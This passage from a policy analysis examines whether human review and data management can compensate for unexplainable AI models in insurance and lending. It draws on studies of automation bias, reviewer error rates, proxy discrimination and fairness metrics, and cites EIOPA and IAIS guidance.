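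Finally, the board decides whether to use the model and who answers for it. IAIS suggests recording who is responsible at each stage, because responsibility can pass from the data scientist who launched a system to the business team that runs it. Directors can ask how often reviewers overturn the model's outputs and how many of those decisions were right. They don't need to understand any single output to ask this, but staff need to have collected the figures.

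A firm will usually need several of these forms of oversight at once. People who review single files can miss a bias that shows only across a group, as with the fraud-detection model, while people who monitor totals would not notice that a clerk had mistyped one applicant's debt.

### Hits and false alarms

Human reviewers can introduce errors as well as correct them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse review with signal detection theory, a standard framework for tasks such as spotting a weapon in an X-rayed suitcase. A reviewer who overturns a wrong output scores a hit, and one who overturns a correct output raises a false alarm. The number of hits and false alarms depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and their response bias, which is how readily they overturn an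 output when in doubt.

Human review can add more errors than it removes, even when reviewers correct most of the wrong decisions and overturn few of the correct ones. In a made-up example, a lender's model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers check all of them and correct 60% of the wrong ones, which is 300, but they also overturn 4% of the 9,500 correct ones, which is 380. The lender ends up with 580 errors, made up of the 200 that the reviewers missed and the 380 that they introduced, compared with 500 without the review.

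Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they create. In the example they correct 300, so they must overturn fewer than 300 of the 9,500 correct decisions, which is about 3.2%. In general, if a share e of the outputs is wrong and reviewers correct a share h of those, their false alarm rate must be below h × e ÷ (1 − e). Equivalently, more than half of all overturns have to be right. In the example only 300 of the 680 were, or 44%.

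The limit tightens as the model improves. If the model made 100 errors instead of 500, reviewers who corrected 60% of them could overturn only 0.6% of the correct decisions before they added more errors than they removed. This is a problem for the supervisors' argument, because they accept an opaque model mainly where it performs better than a readable one, and the better it performs, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.

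Urging reviewers to be more suspicious can also backfire. The table below keeps their sensitivity the same as in the example and changes only how readily they overturn an output. (It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which a reviewer's suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another of the same width, but centred higher, for wrong ones.)

| Reviewers overturn an output | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
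|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly sure | 160 | 64 | 404 |
| As in the example | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| On mild suspicion | 400 | about 1,165 | about 1,265 |

The most hesitant reviewers catch barely a third of the errors, but they leave the lender with the fewest.

All of this treats every error as equally bad, which is rarely true. Suppose reviewers see only refusals, a good loan earns the lender £1,000 and a bad one loses it £5,000. The lender then gains only if more than five out of every six overturns are right. An insurer reviewing refused claims might reasonably accept a lower share of correct overturns, since a wrongful refusal harms a family whose house has burned down far more than a wrongful payment harms the insurer. A firm therefore has to decide what its reviewers are meant to achieve before it can judge whether 4% is too many.

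### What reviewers know that the model doesn't

Reviewers who are more suspicious of a model catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct outputs. To reduce both missed errors and wrongful rejections, they need information or a skill that the model lacks.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) measured how often people are right where a model is wrong. More than 420 people recruited online and the language model GPT-5-mini answered the same questions, on subjects from graduate-level science to working out who was lying. On the test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time. The people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Passing questions to people when the model seemed unsure raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions in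 952.

With perfect knowledge of which questions to pass on, the total could have reached about 78%. But the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, because it was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were members of the public, not specialists, and GPT-5-mini is a small model by current standards, so it is unclear whether professionals would do better than a larger one.

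*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an effect size of 0.23, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

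One group of experiments in this collection used the same interface for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people working with the AI were 69% accurate. On bird photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

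Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model and some without. Those with the model scored a median of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

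For an insurer or a bank, the value of human review depends a lot on what information the reviewer has. An underwriter who has only the nine facts given to the neural network probably can't improve on its output, but one who can also phone the applicant or look at a bank statement might. A firm that relies on review to make up for low explainability should be able to name the information its reviewers have that the model lacks.

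### Accepting what the machine suggests

Even people who know enough to spot an error often let it through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing the research, notes that this bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

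A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who got the unaltered recommendations. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Still, the doctors given the altered recommendations did worse despite their training and their freedom to ignore the recommendations.

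Wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. It gave ten correct suggestions to win their trust, then 12 wrong ones among the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not prevent it. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a commercial product's would be, and the readers had little reason to expect that.

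A reviewer can miss an error even with everything they need on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic checks missed, and participants were told that those checks covered only basic functions. One task was to total a member's charges, and the defect was that the code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and then an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

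In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects. Across both rounds, they went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of 71 tasks, but in 23 of these the extra checks were generic, like running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. In 79% of the cases where they handed in code with the defect still there, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore can't learn much by asking its reviewers whether they think they are checking properly.

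Experiments like these mostly use artificial checking tasks, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes. One exception is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which tracked errors in three real laboratory experiments run by a team of AI agents and a human. The human caught 12% of the agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third, while the agents caught many of their own and some of the human's. The human caught one error by knowing what the output should look like, without needing to know how the agent had arrived at it. The agents' settings allowed steps as small as 0.01 millimetres, but the human noticed that all the measurements fell on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and an agent then found and fixed the fault in the software.

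### Reviewers have preferences of their own

Firms also rely on reviewers to catch discrimination, and the best evidence on this comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose which applicant to hire or lend to in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told people which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

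The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They tended to favour women without AI, men with the generic model, and neither with the fair model. The fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the models. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the grades. Their overrides lost the models' accuracy and still didn't remove the bias. In interviews afterwards, some said they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation or softer qualities. That may be true at work, but in the experiment they had only six facts about each applicant and couldn't meet anyone.

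### Whether explanations help reviewers

Explanations mostly don't seem to make reviewers much better at catching errors, so a model's opacity may not badly weaken human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that gave people explanations and experiments that didn't. Similarly, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

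In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, both models came with LIME weights, which the professionals saw as plus and minus signs next to each fact about an applicant. The generic model's preference for men was therefore visible on the screen, in a row marked "Gender", yet people followed it as often as they followed the fair model. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't measure the effect of showing them.

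The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from text and scans. Some had no help, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses hardly improved accuracy.

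Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors to find and correct the model's errors, but their figures are less clear. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time. This was about the same as for those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning (25.0% to 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was sound). Those who saw the list of five diagnoses followed the top one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, on 16 cases against 15. The advantage of the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. So the reasoning probably helped radiologists to accept good advice more than to reject bad advice.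 Since a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, this result shows only that a well-argued diagnosis is useful to a doctor.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

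One possible reason explanations fail so often is that they help only when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task from scratch. *Trusting the Tool* reports this from earlier experiments. If a chatbot points to the clause on burst pipes, the customer can check its answer without reading the whole insurance policy, and may well do so. A bar chart showing that income lowered a loan score by 22.5 points gives the reviewer nothing to look up.

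Feedback may matter even more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamines the 74 papers in the pooled analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.31. When people got both, the combination did better, with an effect size of 0.30, though the true effect could be zero. No experiment had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback.

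Their explanation is plausible, because someone who finds out which answers were wrong can learn to recognize a bad explanation. But lenders would have trouble learning this way, because that feedback comes years late or never.

These findings support the supervisors' idea in one respect and weaken it in another. If explanations seldom help reviewers, a firm with an opaque model loses little when its reviewers work without them. This supports the premise that oversight can work without explanations, and so favours letting firms compensate. But the same experiments show that reviewers miss a large share of errors with or without explanations, which makes oversight a weak substitute for explainability or anything else. An insurer that cites these experiments to defend an opaque model can't leave out the missed errors.

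Nearly all of the experiments with reviewers added an explanation to an opaque model's output rather than replacing the model with a readable one. A readable model of pneumonia deaths let researchers find and correct the odd weight it gave to asthma. Those researchers were building the model and had time to study all of it, unlike a reviewer working through a queue of patients. Explanations may well be much more useful to people who validate a model than to people who review its outputs. If so, an opaque model mostly hampers validators, whose work these experiments don't measure.

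### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't perform the human oversight that policies require. He also argued that these policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a person appears to be in charge. Green recommended that agencies produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

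The first objection draws partly on Green's own experiments. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people judged cases with the help of a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial gap in them, because people anchored on the number. Gaube and colleagues support the second objection, warning that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and creates an illusion of control.

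Green was writing about governments, but the second objection applies more strongly to banks and insurers that compensate for low explainability. An ordinary oversight rule adds a person to a system that the organisation could have used anyway, whereas under the supervisors' approach the person is part of the reason the firm may use the opaque model. If the reviewer catches very little, the firm loses both the safeguard and that justification for using the model.

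One reply is that critics often use the wrong comparison. In the pooled experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, but they did considerably better than people working without it (an effect of 0.64). A bank whose staff now decide every loan unaided might therefore improve its decisions by giving them a model, even if they never catch many of its mistakes. This is a good argument for using the model as an adviser, but it doesn't show that staff make up for the model's opacity, since the improvement comes from the model.

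A second reply is that oversight does more than correct single outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either would alone. They treat the third as the most demanding. The experiments mostly test error detection and joint performance. Somebody who can switch off a pricing model that has started quoting £3 for a year's car insurance is useful even if they are very bad at judging individual quotes.

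Most defenders of oversight accept that reviewers often fail, but blame their working conditions. They want reviewers to have training, time, independence and the authority to overturn the model's decisions, and they want firms to test whether the reviews work. Several EU and insurance documents include similar measures, as does the oversight article of the EU's AI Act. The evidence that these measures work is uneven.

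### Training, time and authority

The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training, but the flawed recommendations still misled them. The training was not enough, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent evidence on whether it helps to train reviewers or show them how confident the model is. In the coding experiment, programmers who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at catching defects than those who seldom did. Skill at the task seemed to matter more. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

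A firm would probably do better to hire experienced underwriters as reviewers than to send inexperienced ones on an AI course. IAIS asks for training in how to detect false, biased or unfair outcomes, which is more specific than general AI literacy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends practising on cases that the trainer knows to be wrong, which comes closest to the feedback that seems to help people learn.

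The coding experiment also gives some evidence that feedback helps. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. They checked no more often, but their checks were better aimed and they more often recognised what they found. However, every participant saw the results, so practice might explain some of the gain.

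Reviewers who catch errors take longer. Participants in that experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair itself, so giving everyone five more minutes wouldn't produce the same results. But reviewers will probably skip hard cases if their targets leave no room for ones that take ten minutes. At ten minutes each, a reviewer gets through 48 cases in an eight-hour day, so a lender with 10,000 decisions a day would need more than 200 reviewers to check them all.

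This is why it matters so much where reviewers look. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although nobody explained the recommendations to them. The trial can't show which of the two signals caused the improvement, and its range of uncertainty runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, but it is among the best evidence that a firm can improve review without making the model more explainable.

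A warning can wear off quickly, though. In the coding experiment, participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that a single alarming incident or an annual refresher course won't keep reviewers alert for long.

A cheaper change is to have reviewers commit to a decision before they see the model's. This is a type of cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such functions reduce over-reliance. A lender's reviewers would have to decide each case from scratch, which takes too much labour to be practical for more than a fraction of the queue.

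There is much less direct evidence that independence helps. IAIS wants the people who provide oversight to be independent of the model's developers so that they stay objective, but none of these experiments compared independent reviewers with others. Interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that independence from the developers is not sufficient. The 13 professionals they interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer in another department may also go along with an employer that prefers men or wants cases cleared quickly.

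The power to overturn a decision also doesn't make a reviewer good at using it. The professionals in Italy and Germany were completely free to reject the model's choice and did so constantly, but they didn't earn more or discriminate less. They later asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Reviewers still need the authority, since someone who can only approve isn't reviewing anything, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that they should be able to use it without harming their careers. But as the signal detection example shows, a high overturn rate doesn't prove that oversight is working, so firms should track how often overturns were right.

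### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. A firm adds cases with known faults to the queue, counts how many the reviewers stop and removes the rest before they reach a customer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviewers' reports identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. Those reviewers were checking people's work, not an AI's, but they were experts who had agreed to look for flaws.

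Planting faulty cases shows only how many errors reviewers catch. To find out whether review does more good than harm, a firm also has to plant many cases it knows to be correct. The reviewers in the made-up example wrongly overturn 4% of correct decisions, and review does more harm than good if that rate is above 3.2%. If the lender tested them on 1,000 correct cases, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points either way, too wide to show whether they were above or below that limit. With 5,000 cases the margin would fall to about half a point, just narrow enough to tell.

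Few firms will want to run a full test of their reviewers for every system. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see the same difficulty for the authorities that enforce oversight rules. A checklist is simple but may miss whether the oversight works, while proper tests with real reviewers take a lot of resources in each setting. A firm could reasonably save the full test for systems where it relies on reviewers to make up for something missing, such as an explanation. It could then report the hit and false alarm rates to the board, in line with the IAIS suggestion that senior managers set performance measures for AI systems and report on them regularly.

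Errors planted to test reviewers also have to resemble the real ones. An insurer that estimates repair costs from photographs can plant an estimate of £200 for a car with a crushed bonnet, because any assessor can see it is wrong. A lender can plant a mistyped debt or a missing payslip. But it can't plant a creditworthy applicant whom the model wrongly expects to default, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid.

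## Data management for a model that cannot be explained

The lender doesn't know whether people who didn't get a loan would have repaid one, which is a problem for its model as well as for testing its reviewers. The model learned about repayment only from people who got a loan, so its predictions for everyone else are partly guesswork. The lender could fix this with better data, but not by improving its reviewers.

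Data management includes finding and fixing gaps like this one, and most of it doesn't require understanding the model. EIOPA wants the data behind an AI system to be accurate, complete and appropriate. Its Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics had taken the same standard from the EU's capital rules for insurers, which apply it to the models that calculate how much capital an insurer must hold. Accurate data have no material errors. Complete data go back far enough and leave out nothing relevant without a reason. Appropriateness depends on what the firm wants the model to do, and it is harder to check and easier to forget.

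### Three stages and their records

IAIS divides data management into collection, preparation and post-processing. Post-processing mostly means checking the model's results. The annex to EIOPA's Opinion lists eleven records that a firm could keep for its higher-risk systems. The 2021 expert group drew up the list, and EIOPA offers it only as an example. The records that matter most for a model that cannot be explained fit the three stages as follows.

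| Stage | What the firm checks | What it records | Which job of an explanation this can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Whether the sources suit the purpose and cover the people the model will affect | How it selected, collected and labelled the data, and how it looked for bias | Part of validation, part of accountability |
| Preparation | Duplicates, invalid entries, missing values and proxy variables | Each input and its range, the split into training and test data, how and why it built any new input | Finding errors in the data, part of accountability |
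| Results | Accuracy, and differences between groups of people | How it measures performance, what level is good enough, when and how it corrects the data | Finding unlawful bias, part of validation |

At the collection stage, a firm can find many gaps in its data by counting. The expert group asks insurers to look for people who are missing from the data, such as those who rarely use digital services, and to cover adverse situations where possible. A motor insurer that trains a model on users of its phone app may find that only a dozen of them are drivers over 80. The model will still give an 83-year-old a price that looks like any other. A SHAP chart might attribute part of that price to age, but it wouldn't show how few older drivers the training data included, so counting is more useful than an explanation for this part of validation.

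Labels, the answers that a model learns to reproduce, such as "fraud" or "repaid", need more thought. A claim usually gets the label "fraud" only if somebody investigated it, so if handlers used to investigate one ethnic group more often, the data will show more fraud in that group. EIOPA's list includes a record of how the firm built its labels, and a team that has to write this down has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

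Data preparation catches errors that produce implausible values. A simple range check will flag a debt of £15 million for someone who earns £30,000, but it won't flag a debt of £1,500 entered as £15,000. To catch that error, the lender would have to compare the entry with a second source or show it to the applicant, who will spot the mistake without any explanation of the model. IAIS expects insurers to let customers see and correct the data held on them, including data from third parties. Showing people their data is the closest that data management comes to giving them reasons, but it works only when the data are wrong. An applicant whose data are all correct still doesn't know which entries led to the refusal.

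For high-impact systems, the list also covers the training data, the code and the settings, including the seeds for the random number generator. With these, an auditor can rebuild the model and confirm that it refused a particular applicant. Rerunning the model won't explain the refusal, but the records also allow experiments. For example, the insurer whose repair photographs come mostly from one chain of garages could retrain the model without that chain's photographs and see how its estimates change. EIOPA accepts other ways to keep a model auditable if storing all this is too burdensome.

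For a firm with an opaque model, the most informative record may be the one on technical choices, which covers why the firm picked one type of algorithm over others and what it gave up in explainability. It lets a supervisor see whether anyone tried a good readable model first. But a firm can fill in all eleven records without much checking. An entry such as "The team considered bias and found none" would be acceptable on paper, so a supervisor should also ask for the test and its result.

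### Two harmless inputs

Clean inputs don't guarantee a sound model, because a model can combine inputs in ways that nobody checked. EIOPA asks insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove unlawful proxies from their data. IAIS warns that it may not be enough to remove inputs that individually correlate with a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, because a customer's address, job and shopping habits may together reveal their ethnicity or gender without the programmer noticing.

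In an extreme made-up case, a motor insurer has 100 customers, half of them from an ethnic minority. The insurer doesn't give its model anyone's ethnicity. Two of the model's inputs are whether the customer rents their home and whether they pay the premium monthly.

| Rents home | Pays monthly | Customers | Of whom in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 25 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 25 |
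| Yes | Yes | 25 | 0 |

Of the 50 customers who rent, 25 belong to the minority, and so do 25 of the 50 who don't rent. The split is the same for monthly payment. Each input has zero correlation with ethnicity, so a check of one variable at a time passes both. But anyone who knows both inputs can tell a customer's ethnicity with certainty, because the minority are the customers who either rent or pay monthly but not both (an exclusive-or pattern).

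A neural network could learn to charge £650 to customers with exactly one "yes" and £500 to everyone else. It might do so if minority customers' past claims had cost more, for example because more of these customers park on the street. Minority customers with a garage would then pay for a risk they don't have, and the insurer could truthfully say that it never used ethnicity.

An ordinary GLM could hardly do this. It has one factor for renting and one for paying monthly. If each factor adds 20%, every minority customer pays 1.2 times the base price, while the others pay either the base price or 1.44 times it, which averages 1.22. To charge the minority more, somebody would have to add a factor for the combination, which would appear in the tariff table. Checking one variable at a time was therefore a reasonable test for a simple GLM, but a firm that moves to an opaque model can't keep relying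 on it.

The insurer can catch this pattern by training a second model to predict each customer's protected group, here ethnicity, from all the inputs together. In the example, a decision tree that uses both inputs gets all 100 customers right, where guessing would get about 50. The second model has to be able to combine inputs, because a plain logistic regression on these two would do no better than guessing. Checking every pair by hand would not be enough, because three inputs can together reveal ethnicity even when no pair of them does, and twenty inputs have 1,140 triples as well as 190 pairs.

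The other test is to compare the model's results by group. The minority pay £650 on average and the others £500, and the insurer can see this without knowing how the model sets prices. Real proxies are less exact, but the test still works. If only 20 of the 25 customers in each "exactly one yes" row belonged to the minority, and 5 of the 25 in each of the other rows, the averages would be £620 and £530, even though renting and paying monthly would each still have no correlation with ethnicity.

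Before building a model, a firm can test whether its data could be used to predict who belongs to a protected group. Once the model exists, the firm can compare its results across groups to see how it treats them in practice. The first test will nearly always find a link, since postcodes, names and habits all carry some information about who people are. The expert group singles out data from wearables, car trackers and social media for this reason. A firm that removed every input that helps to predict a protected group might have little left to price with, and EIOPA accepts that some proxies have a legitimate purpose. Comparing results is therefore the more useful test, provided the firm knows who belongs to which group.

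### Comparing results by group

Insurers often don't know their customers' ethnicity, and the law may not let them ask. IAIS suggests collecting protected information where that is legal, or else using census or tax figures for each postcode. Postcode figures are a weak substitute. If the minority in the example made up half of every postcode, comparing postcodes would show no difference, even though every minority customer paid £150 more. Differences are also hard to detect in small groups. If a lender approves 60% of 50 minority applicants, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a fairly large gap could be chance.

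A firm with good data on groups still has to decide what counts as equal treatment. EIOPA's annex lists several definitions, and two reasonable-sounding ones can conflict. Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a high or low score, and the lender approves everyone with a high score.

| | Majority (100 applicants) | Minority (100 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75, of whom 60 would repay | 25, of whom 20 would repay |
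| Low score | 25, of whom 10 would repay | 75, of whom 30 would repay |
| Would repay in total | 70 | 50 |

The score is calibrated, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups (80% for a high score and 40% for a low one). The lender can reasonably call this fair, but a minority applicant who would have repaid can reasonably disagree, because the lender approves only 20 of the 50 people in the minority who would repay (40%), compared with 60 of 70 in the majority (86%). The model fails the test of equalised odds, which requires the approval rate among people who would repay to be the same in every group, and likewise the approval rate among people who wouldn't.

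The lender can't resolve this by improving its data a little. Suppose better data let it approve 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. It would then approve 62 majority applicants, of whom 56 would repay (90%), and 50 minority applicants, of whom 40 would repay (80%). Equalised odds would hold, but an approved applicant's chance of repaying would depend on their group. Whenever groups repay at different rates and the model wrongly approves some applicants and wrongly rejects others, it must fail at least one of the two tests.

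Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, is even harder to reconcile with accuracy. In the table, the lender approves 75% of the majority and 25% of the minority. A model that made no mistakes would approve 70% and 50%, so it would also fail the test. EIOPA warns that some of these group tests can contradict actuarial fairness, the principle that customers with the same risk pay the same price.

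So someone at the firm has to choose a fairness test, and if they choose after seeing the results, they can pick whichever one the model passes. IAIS's version of the record-keeping list includes the system's fairness objectives and the measures for them, which helps if the firm writes them down before seeing the results. IAIS also summarises a 2024 letter in which New York's insurance regulator encourages insurers to use several measures, such as the ratio of approval rates between groups and the odds of refusal. For the lender above, the ratio is 0.33, and a minority applicant's odds of refusal are nine times a majority applicant's. Reporting several measures makes a bad result harder to hide, but it doesn't settle which measure should count.

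Group comparisons find bias better than the reviewers in Italy and Germany did, who followed the model that favoured men as often as the one that didn't. However, the comparisons don't show the cause. The last item on New York's list is to find which variables drive a disparity, and its suggested methods include Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. An insurer that finds a £150 gap without an explanation knows it has a problem, but to learn whether the gap comes from a lawful factor like engine size, it needs either some of the explanation it was trying to do without or many experiments with the inputs.

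### Accurate data and the wrong question

A comparison by group also depends on choosing the right outcome to compare. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a slide presentation of the study, reports that the program reaches 70 million patients a year.

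The program predicted costs accurately, but American health care spends less on Black patients because they have worse access to it. If two patients are equally ill and one has bills of $10,000 while the other, who struggles to see a doctor, has bills of $6,000, an accurate cost forecast places the second patient lower on the list.

The cost figures were accurate, so cleaning them would not have helped. The model would probably also have passed a test comparing predicted with actual costs, even with separate results for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. Explanations of individual scores might not have helped much, because heavy weights on past bills look sensible in a model that forecasts bills. The first record on EIOPA's list could have helped, because it covers the purpose of the system and how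 the firm translated that purpose into the model. A reader could see from it, without access to the model, that predicting next year's costs is different from finding the sickest patients.

The pneumonia network that ranked asthma patients as low-risk had the same kind of fault, since its records were accurate but dangerous to use for the hospitals' purpose. Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the asthma pattern would be right for an insurer. Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often, so an insurer setting aside money for surviving patients' care would make more accurate estimates by including the pattern.

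The researchers found the pattern through a second model, trained on the same records, that produced readable rules. This matters for anyone who hopes to catch such patterns by managing data, because examining the network had not revealed it. One of the rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death, which the doctors on the project recognised as a true pattern in the data and were able to explain. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team could have repaired the network, for instance by dropping the asthma input, but abandoned it because nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home.

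That caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model shows the effect of each input as a curve and of each of ten pairs of inputs as a small map. It again showed the asthma pattern, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, both of which the rules from the 1990s had missed. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.849 of the best opaque model in the comparison.

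The same model exposed a fault in the records. Its curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and the researchers found that 91% of patients were recorded with a heart rate of zero. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered zero for every rate considered normal, since no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Charting the heart rate column, an ordinary step in preparing data, would also have revealed this, but no chart of a single column would have shown that asthma patients had low risk because they got better care.

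A firm with an opaque model can borrow this method by fitting a readable model to the same data and asking people who know the business to look for patterns that make no sense. This checks the data, since it shows what patterns they contain whether or not the opaque model uses them. It also takes little effort, and without something like it, insurers would find it hard to meet IAIS's request that they regularly document the causal relationships implied by certain high-risk systems. But the second model may miss what the first has learned, as the rules missed chest pain. The check also relies on readability, which the firm gave up when it chose the opaque model, so it is only partly a substitute for explainability.

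Caruana also argues against simply deleting troublesome inputs such as asthma, race or gender, and would keep them in the data and then edit a readable model. The expert group, however, wants insurers to remove protected characteristics and unjustified proxies from the training data. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a firm that has chosen an opaque model can't edit it in this way. Such a firm should keep protected characteristics out of the model's inputs where the law requires it, but hold them in a separate file if it legally can, because it needs them to run either of the tests that catch the problem in the renting and monthly payment example.

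### Data that look harmless

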